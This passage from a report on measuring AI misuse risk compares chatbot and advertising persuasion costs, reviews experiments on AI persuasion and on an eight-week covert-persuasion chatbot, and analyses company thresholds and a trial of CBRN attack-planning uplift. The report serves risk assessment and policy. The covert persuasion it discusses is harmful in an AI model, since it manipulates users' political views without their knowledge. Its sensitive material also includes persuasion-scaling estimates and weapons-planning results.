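The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's laboratory effect to 1% and left the chatbot's at 100%. If a share $d$ of the laboratory effect survives, the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter in dollars is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 \times d} = \frac{1}{d}$$

since a view costs five cents and the laboratory effect is five percentage points. For the cheapest chatbot conversation, the cost is $2.39 divided by the same 0.05 and by whatever share of the chatbot's effect survives.

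| Share of laboratory effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot on survey panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $4,780 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $341 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $80 |
| 100% (no discount) | $1 | $48 |

The published comparison is between the advertisement's figure in the top row and the chatbot's in the bottom row. With the median expert answer for the advertisement and no discount for the chatbot, the ranking reverses: the advertisement costs $7 and the chatbot $48. If both get the same discount, the chatbot costs 48 times as much as the advertisement, because the two were equally persuasive in the laboratory and a conversation costs 48 times as much as a view.

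The chatbot's laboratory effect should arguably be discounted less than the advertisement's. A person who types replies to a chatbot must be paying some attention, while a person with an advertisement on the screen may not be watching it. The survey panel is also close to the conditions of the experiment, which recruited from the same company. But the advertisement is cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot if slightly more than 2% of its laboratory effect survives, and most of the experts probably expected more than that.

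The social media figures should be discounted more than the panel's. Chen and colleagues found that people on the survey panel were more willing to engage than those who came through social media. The $53 estimate also counts everyone who typed at least one message to the chatbot. Of those 102 people, 73 typed a second message, and counting only them raises the cost to about $73.

The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the advertisement's price, which was $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views by Google's own figures. At those prices, an advertisement that keeps only 1% of its laboratory effect costs $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, still well below the chatbot's cost.

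Using the three-minute video's five-point lasting effect favours the advertisement, because Chen and colleagues picked that video for having been very persuasive in earlier research. They didn't measure how long the effect of the shorter advertisements lasted. If it was only a fifth as large after a month, the $7 would become $36, still below $48 but not by much.

Chen and colleagues called the 1% conservative because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. It is conservative if the aim is to avoid underestimating the danger from AI, because it makes the alternative look weak. The median discount further strengthens their broader conclusion that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing methods. But the $48-to-$100 comparison summarizes their evidence poorly, because it depends on a choice between expert guesses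 that differ by a factor of 60.

Outside evidence doesn't settle the right discount. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, which is consistent with both the 0.05-point effect at 1% and the 0.7-point effect at 14%.

### Ranking by reach

A low price per vote is of little use to a campaign that runs out of people to talk to. The survey panel had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win over about 5,500. That is too few for a campaign that needs 20,000 votes, however much it spends on the panel.

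Chen and colleagues' figures for audience size allow a second ranking. The costs below assume that prices stay the same as a campaign grows.

| Campaign | People it goes out to | Total cost | Voters persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisements, 1% of effect survives | 42 million | $2.1 million | 21,000 |
| Video advertisements, 14% survives | 42 million | $2.1 million | 294,000 |
| Chatbot, whole survey panel | 110,000 | $263,000 | 5,500 |
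| Chatbot, paid invitations on social media | 130 million | $4.2 million | 57,000 |

With the published figure of 1%, the social media chatbot persuades more people than a month of video advertisements, but it has to reach three times as many people to do so and costs twice as much. This result therefore need not contradict the conclusion that advertisements are easier to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 0.88% typed at least two messages. If 5% of those changed their minds, the campaign would persuade 0.044% of everyone who saw the invitation, compared with 0.05% of those who saw the video. With the same audience of 42 million, the chatbot would persuade about 18,600 people.

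The estimate of 57,000 is probably too high, because the invitations came from a university and people respond to universities more readily than to other organisations. The estimate also assumes that the next 130 million people would respond as often as the first 8,253.

Under the published assumptions, the survey panel is the cheapest method but has the smallest reach. With the median discount, video advertisements are the cheapest and have the largest reach.

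### Stronger persuaders in 2026

Newer models are more persuasive than the ones behind these estimates. In the study by Chen, Kalla and Le, all four models beat the campaign video on college fees. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from the earlier study. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information made it less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, but the same instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive. An assessor who tries only one set of instructions could therefore underestimate a model.

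These models were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the video on college fees and 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisement on the minimum wage. If these advantages lasted, the cheapest chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48 to between $21 and $32, still at least three times the advertisement's $7. To match the advertisement, a $2.39 conversation would have to persuade a third of the people who have it, and they would have to stay persuaded for a month.

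The strongest evidence on quality comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. Participants exchanged typed messages with either a person or an AI model and weren't told which. Three of the experiments measured agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

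| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The human experts were 56 debaters, including four world champions, and they had strong incentives to try hard. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

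The AI had an advantage because it wrote more and responded faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was closely correlated with how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

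Assessors will find that AI improves the quality of persuasion if they compare whole conversations, but not if they compare messages of equal length and speed. Comparing whole conversations is better, because a real propagandist has no reason to slow the AI down. But the advantage may be smaller on platforms with short messages, or with people who won't read 300 words.

An AI that is only as persuasive as a human debater still saves labour. At £30 an hour, a debater's time for a 14-minute conversation costs £7. Paying the listener the £12 an hour that participants received adds £2.80. Replacing the debater with an AI removes most of the £9.80 total, but a propagandist who has to pay for an audience still has to spend the £2.80. In Chen and colleagues' estimate, which has no human persuader, computing accounts for only five cents of the $2.39, so making the AI free would lower the cost per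 persuaded voter from $48 to $47.

### From opinions to money

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

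The difference is less than 15 pence a person, so the ratio makes it sound larger than it is. Nobody could give more than £1, so the experiment couldn't have found a large difference in money. The canvassers also had to type, and some of them may be more persuasive in person. The experiment is still good evidence that AI can affect behaviour as well as survey answers, although a small gift to a well-known charity is very different from a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, so an assessor can't estimate one from the other.

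Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted the participants, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

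The cost of a changed mind depends on when the assessor measures the effect. Immediately after the conversation, Chen and colleagues' chatbot had an effect of 13 points, or $18 per persuaded voter on the survey panel. After five weeks the cost was $48. If the chatbot's effect shrank to 14% of its original size, as the effect of AI did in the British experiments, the cost would be about $131. The effects of advertisements fade too, so fading alone doesn't change the ranking. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the election, but competition for attention is greatest then.

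### Covert persuasion by a chatbot people already use

All of these campaigns have to find an audience, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such a chatbot could change people's political views by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

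Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

That conclusion holds for a campaign that has to attract listeners. For somebody who controls the chatbot, the total change in opinion depends on how many people each method reaches. The covert method reaches every user who brings up the subject, and its one-point effect is an average that includes users who seldom or never do. To match it, an open conversation that shifts opinion by 21 points would have to reach about 5% of users. In Chen and colleagues' test, only 0.88% of the people who saw the paid invitation typed at least two messages. At that rate, open persuasion would shift average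 opinion across the whole audience by about 0.2 points, a fifth of the covert effect.

Among 100 million users, one percentage point is a million people. That would be a serious amount of influence, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. If the three groups were about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap as small as the one between covert persuasion and the ordinary chatbot. The true effect could be zero or two points, a difference of two million people at this scale, so a much larger experiment would be worth the money.

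Access is the most important requirement for covert persuasion. A foreign government can buy advertisements or write posts, but to use this method it would have to run a popular chatbot, break into one, or pressure the company that owns it. Chen, Kalla and Le also warn about malicious actors who gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information. An assessor should therefore treat the company, and anyone who could take control of its model, as a separate kind of attacker from an ordinary user.

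### Looking for effects outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in the laboratory, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. According to Tadepalli, there is no evidence of such effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the milder argument that turning the ability to persuade into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

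The lack of visible effects is good evidence against very large ones, because somebody would have noticed if AI had moved whole electorates by 13 points. It is much weaker evidence against small effects. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't detect a one-point shift, and an even smaller shift can decide a close election.

Reach is also the part most likely to change. Hackenburg and colleagues note that US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that campaigns were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes persuade them. A campaign that already has voters' phone numbers doesn't need to pay a survey company to find them.

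Chen and colleagues' numbers allow a rough estimate of how well texting would have to work. An AI conversation with a five-point lasting effect could cost no more than about 36 cents to match the advertisement's $7 per persuaded voter. Computing costs five cents, which leaves 31 cents to find somebody willing to talk. If a text costs three cents to send, about one recipient in ten would have to hold a real conversation with the AI, roughly 11 times the share who did so after seeing the paid invitation on social media.

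## Deciding how much added risk is too much, and reporting it

An uplift figure can guide a decision only if the developer has said how much uplift matters and what it will do when a model provides that much. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and their system card, *GPT-5.6*, describes safeguards tailored to each model. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards this required. In both cases, crossing a threshold changed the conditions of release but did not rule it out.

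### What the thresholds count

Company thresholds describe in words the uplift that matters. OpenAI's appear in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic's are in its July 2026 policy. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, compare several companies' wording in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

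| Threshold | Wording | What it mainly counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, CBRN weapons | "Material" uplift that lets non-experts "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Skill and quality | Help for experts |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Skill | Time or money saved by people who could already do it |
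| OpenAI, cyberattacks | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Labour and scale | Cheaper attacks on poorly defended targets |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Possibly any cost | Help for specialists |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Access to specialists | Faster work by a team that already has one |

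"Material", "meaningful" and "significant" mean much the same thing, but the thresholds that use them differ in who gets the help and what they can then do. None of the weapons thresholds clearly covers a model that halves the time a trained team needs.

OpenAI's cyber threshold comes closest to the idea of a binding constraint, since it depends on whether a bottleneck has been removed. But a model meets it only by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful security holes. The cheap agents that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses. A model that helped only with such attacks might stay below the threshold, even if it made many small businesses feasible targets.

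Meta's February 2025 threshold covered only disasters that would not occur without the particular model, so it left out even a 99% saving on an attack that was already possible. Gupta and colleagues quote a newer Meta document that refers to the "level of uplift" over textbooks, the internet and existing AI, and that uplift could include savings. Google DeepMind's wording describes attackers by their resources, so money matters at least in defining the attacker. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for persuasion because the company chose to handle it elsewhere when it made the changes described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

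Companies rarely attach numbers to these words. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. This is a demanding standard for a young industry. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but it still doesn't put a number on "significantly help".

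Vague wording is also a legal problem. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. It would be hard to prove that a company ignored "meaningful" uplift if nobody had agreed how much uplift that meant.

A misuse threshold could be a concrete number, such as a rise of five percentage points over web search in the share of novices who complete a task. Anthropic already uses numbers for automated AI research, where one test is whether models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Some caution is fair, because a number chosen too early may be a bad one, like the fivefold threshold that Anthropic's own 2025 trial could never have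 reached.

OpenAI's wording may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

### A threshold with numbers

Gupta and colleagues turned "material uplift" into a statistical test and tried it on an unreleased model. More than 500 people with little scientific training wrote attack plans for fictional characters. For three of the four kinds of weapon, the character was a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people. In the nuclear scenario, the character was a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain and move material.

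The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One planned for a six-hour day with an ordinary search engine, and another did so with the model. The third planned without the model on the first day, then returned on a second day for four hours to revise its plans with the model.

Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model then graded every stage, from acquiring materials to avoiding arrest. Technical experts scored accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated each stage's chance of success. Specialists in terrorism and organised crime estimated the chance that the authorities would stop the plot. Both groups also estimated how likely the whole plan was to succeed.

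The model provides material uplift if at least one of these measures passes two tests:

1. The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures at once.
2. The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range, which means ten percentage points for a probability.

The measure has to pass two tests, one for writing a plan from scratch ("generative" uplift) and one for improving an existing plan ("revisionist" uplift). The distinction matters because a person who doesn't know where to start needs different help from a person whose plan contains a mistake. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a study of only one would have been misleading. This difference also makes it odd to require both. A model that was excellent at correcting plans but useless for starting them would never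 meet the threshold, although plenty of attackers might already have a plan.

Gupta and colleagues added criteria that apply only to plans written with the model. The table shows two of them. The delivery thresholds are based on real plots. For example, attackers used the agent in 214 of 387 known chemical plots, or about 55%.

| Weapon | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level (threshold 10%) | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) |
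|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) |

Only the radiological results met every criterion. In response, the developers added training data aimed at the problem and updated the content-filtering system. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

All four domains passed the expert-level criterion, so it did little to separate them. It also doesn't measure marginal risk, because a good textbook might pass too. Oddly, the delivery thresholds are highest where past attackers have most often managed to use their weapon, so a model has to make chemical plans far more reliable than radiological ones before its help counts.

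The ten-point rule also works badly for some measures. The technical experts estimated that the biological plans made with the model's help had, on average, about a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the increase would have been less than ten points. A rise from 0.5% to 2.6% would be about fivefold and, for a pandemic, extremely serious, but under the rule it would not count as material uplift. The other measures could still have shown material uplift, so the biological result isn't meaningless. But for rare, severe outcomes, the threshold should be a smaller difference or a ratio.

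The revision result has a separate weakness, because no group revised its plans without the model. Suppose four more hours with a search engine would have raised a score by six points, and the model added another five. The measured effect of the model would be 11 points instead of five. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would fix this.

Since nobody carried out the plans, the probabilities are experts' predictions. The study also fixed each attacker's budget and the participants' working hours, so it could not show whether the model saved money or time. "Material uplift" here means a better plan, which is mostly a matter of skill and quality.

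### Missed dangers and false alarms

Testing many measures makes it more likely that one will cross a threshold by chance. If a model has no effect and an assessor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each result would have to reach the 0.25% level.

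Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such a strict correction can hide real risks. They think missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend reporting results both with and without the correction. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an uplift as large as the threshold. The upper limit in the Active Site trial was about seven percentage points, so the trial would support a claim that the uplift was below ten points, but not that it was below five. The developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the data, because otherwise it could pick one that the model passes.

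### One score or several

An assessor who has measured several costs can combine them into one score, as Google DeepMind's researchers proposed for cyberattacks, or report each separately. A simple combined score multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up:

$$S = w_{\text{money}}\,m + w_{\text{time}}\,t + w_{\text{skill}}\,s$$

Suppose an assessor rates how much two models reduce each cost, from zero (not at all) to ten (almost completely).

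| Model | Money | Time | Skill | Score with weights of 20%, 20% and 60% | Score with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

If the developer restricts any model that scores above five, it restricts only A under the first set of weights and only B under the second. The first set might suit someone worried about novices making weapons, and the second someone worried about fraud. If money and time have equal weights, the ranking flips when the weight on skill falls below about 45%. A reader who saw only the final scores would not know that the decision depended on the choice of weights.

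A single score makes it easy to compare releases and apply a rule, but weights that suit one danger may not suit another. Gupta and colleagues think technical help matters more for chemical and biological weapons, while help with evading the authorities matters more for nuclear smuggling. Adding the scores also hides any single obstacle that would stop an attack. A model could score highly for saving an attacker money and time even if the attacker still can't get an essential material.

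Separate entries avoid these problems but are harder to act on. If a model saves attackers a lot of time and no money, a company that wants to release it can emphasise that it saves no money. Setting a threshold for every entry in advance, and acting if any entry exceeds its threshold, leaves less room for this. Even then, several modest effects can combine into a large one. If the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the harm per success each rise by 40%, the risk rises to 3.8 times its old level, although every entry might be below its threshold.

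It therefore makes sense to publish the separate entries and use them to estimate the added harm from a named attacker. That estimate also combines the entries into one score, but its weights come from assumptions about how the attack works, and critics can check those assumptions. If the estimate is too uncertain to use, setting thresholds for the separate entries is a reasonable fallback.

### How good the evidence is

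A table of costs can make a guess look as solid as a trial result. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three stages, which can also be used to label the evidence behind each cost.

*Plausibility* is whether a model can do the task at all. Experts usually test it by trying to get the model to do the task. In one classroom exercise, students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. This showed that the misuse was plausible but left the uplift unknown, because nobody tested whether a search engine would have done as well. If a model fails, that is only weak evidence that it can't do the task, because a better prompt or extra software might bring out an ability the testers missed.

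*Performance* is how well, reliably, cheaply and easily the model does the task compared with the alternatives. The evidence comes from benchmarks, cost calculations and experiments, some of them outside the laboratory. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which researchers sent letters written by people or by AI to 7,132 US state legislators, who replied to the AI-written letters only slightly less often. That is better evidence about a campaign to fake public opinion than a survey of whether people find the letters convincing, but it doesn't show that anybody is running such a campaign.

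*Observed use* is evidence of who is misusing the model, for what and how often. Companies can monitor their own services, while journalists and other investigators look for misuse of models that anyone can download. Actual misuse may differ from what anyone expected. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that published encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Observed use can't replace tested performance, because attackers try to stay hidden and a case count doesn't show how much the model helped. For an unreleased model, a lack of observed misuse is almost no evidence about its risk.

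One assessment may need different labels for different costs. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the $50 run on the UK institute's simulated network is tested performance, while the NCSC's reports of cheap agents are observed use. For biological weapons, laboratory trials tested skill and success, but claims that AI makes materials easier to obtain are at most plausible. For political persuasion, researchers have tested the strength of messages far more thoroughly than they have observed their effects on elections.

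### A one-page report

An assessor could put all of this on one page. The entries below are invented and use the fake bank fraud from earlier in the report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Criminal gang with $10,000 to spend |
| Attack | Impersonating a bank to steal $3,000 from each victim |
| Model | Name and version, tested with safeguards switched off |
| Baselines and date | Web search without AI; best open-weight model on 1 December 2026 |
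| Threshold, set before testing | Cost per victim at least 50% below that with the open-weight model |
| Costs not measured | Risk of arrest; laundering the money; getting past the model's safeguards |

| Cost or result | Web search | Open-weight model | New model (plausible range) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: set-up | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | Assumed |
| Money: each target | $10 | $2 | $1 ($0.50–$2) | Tested |
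| Time: days to launch | 20 | 18 | 17 (15–19) | Tested |
| Skill: lowest level that succeeds | Proficient | Layman | Layman | Tested |
| Access: accounts to receive money | Needed | Needed | Needed | Observed |
| Scale: targets for $10,000 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 (500–2,000) | Calculated |
| Quality: share of targets who pay | 2% | 2% | 2% | Assumed |
| Cost per victim | $5,000 | $1,000 | $500 ($250–$1,000) | Calculated |

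In the central estimate, the new model halves the cost per victim compared with the open-weight model, which just meets the threshold. At the top of the range, it saves nothing. The report also shows that the most useful further research would be to test how many people respond to the new model's messages. Nobody has done this, and if only 1% responded, the cost per victim would rise back to $1,000. The company would learn much less from spending another week timing the gang's preparations.

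The list of unmeasured costs deserves as much attention as the numbers. Here it includes the effort of getting past the model's safeguards, which might cancel the gang's saving and which testers could measure before release.

### What restrictions cost lawful users

Marginal risk is only one side of a release decision, because restricting a model also limits lawful use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". It recommends comparing the harm from misuse with the value of lawful use, and asking how precisely a restriction reduces misuse without reducing lawful use.

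Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, each from a different attacker. A filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the others, so it blocks 90 attackers and 9,999 lawful users. If each mistaken block costs the user $1 in lost time, the filter is worthwhile when a blocked attacker would otherwise have caused more than about $111 of harm on average. But if four out of five blocked attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the filter keeps only 18 from getting it, and the break-even harm rises to about $556 for each of them. Anyone deciding whether to use the filter therefore needs to know the marginal risk as well as the filter's error rates.

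A pandemic weapon could do so much harm that even a crude filter may be justified, despite the legitimate requests it blocks. Fraud is a harder case, because a request for a fraudulent email can look the same as a request for a marketing email. Some tools have so little lawful value that even a small marginal risk would justify restricting them. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of an app designed to remove women's clothes from photographs.

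Developers can also make restrictions more precise. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, so a vaccine researcher might get help that the filters block for other users. Its current policy also requires the company to explain in its published risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks.

Benefits should be measured against the same baseline as harm. If attackers can switch to an equally good model, most lawful users probably can too, so they lose less from a restriction than it first appears. A company that counts competitors' models when it estimates the harm, but ignores them when it estimates the benefits, will make release look better than it is. Counting defenders' gains twice, once as attacks prevented and again as a benefit to the public, would have the same effect.
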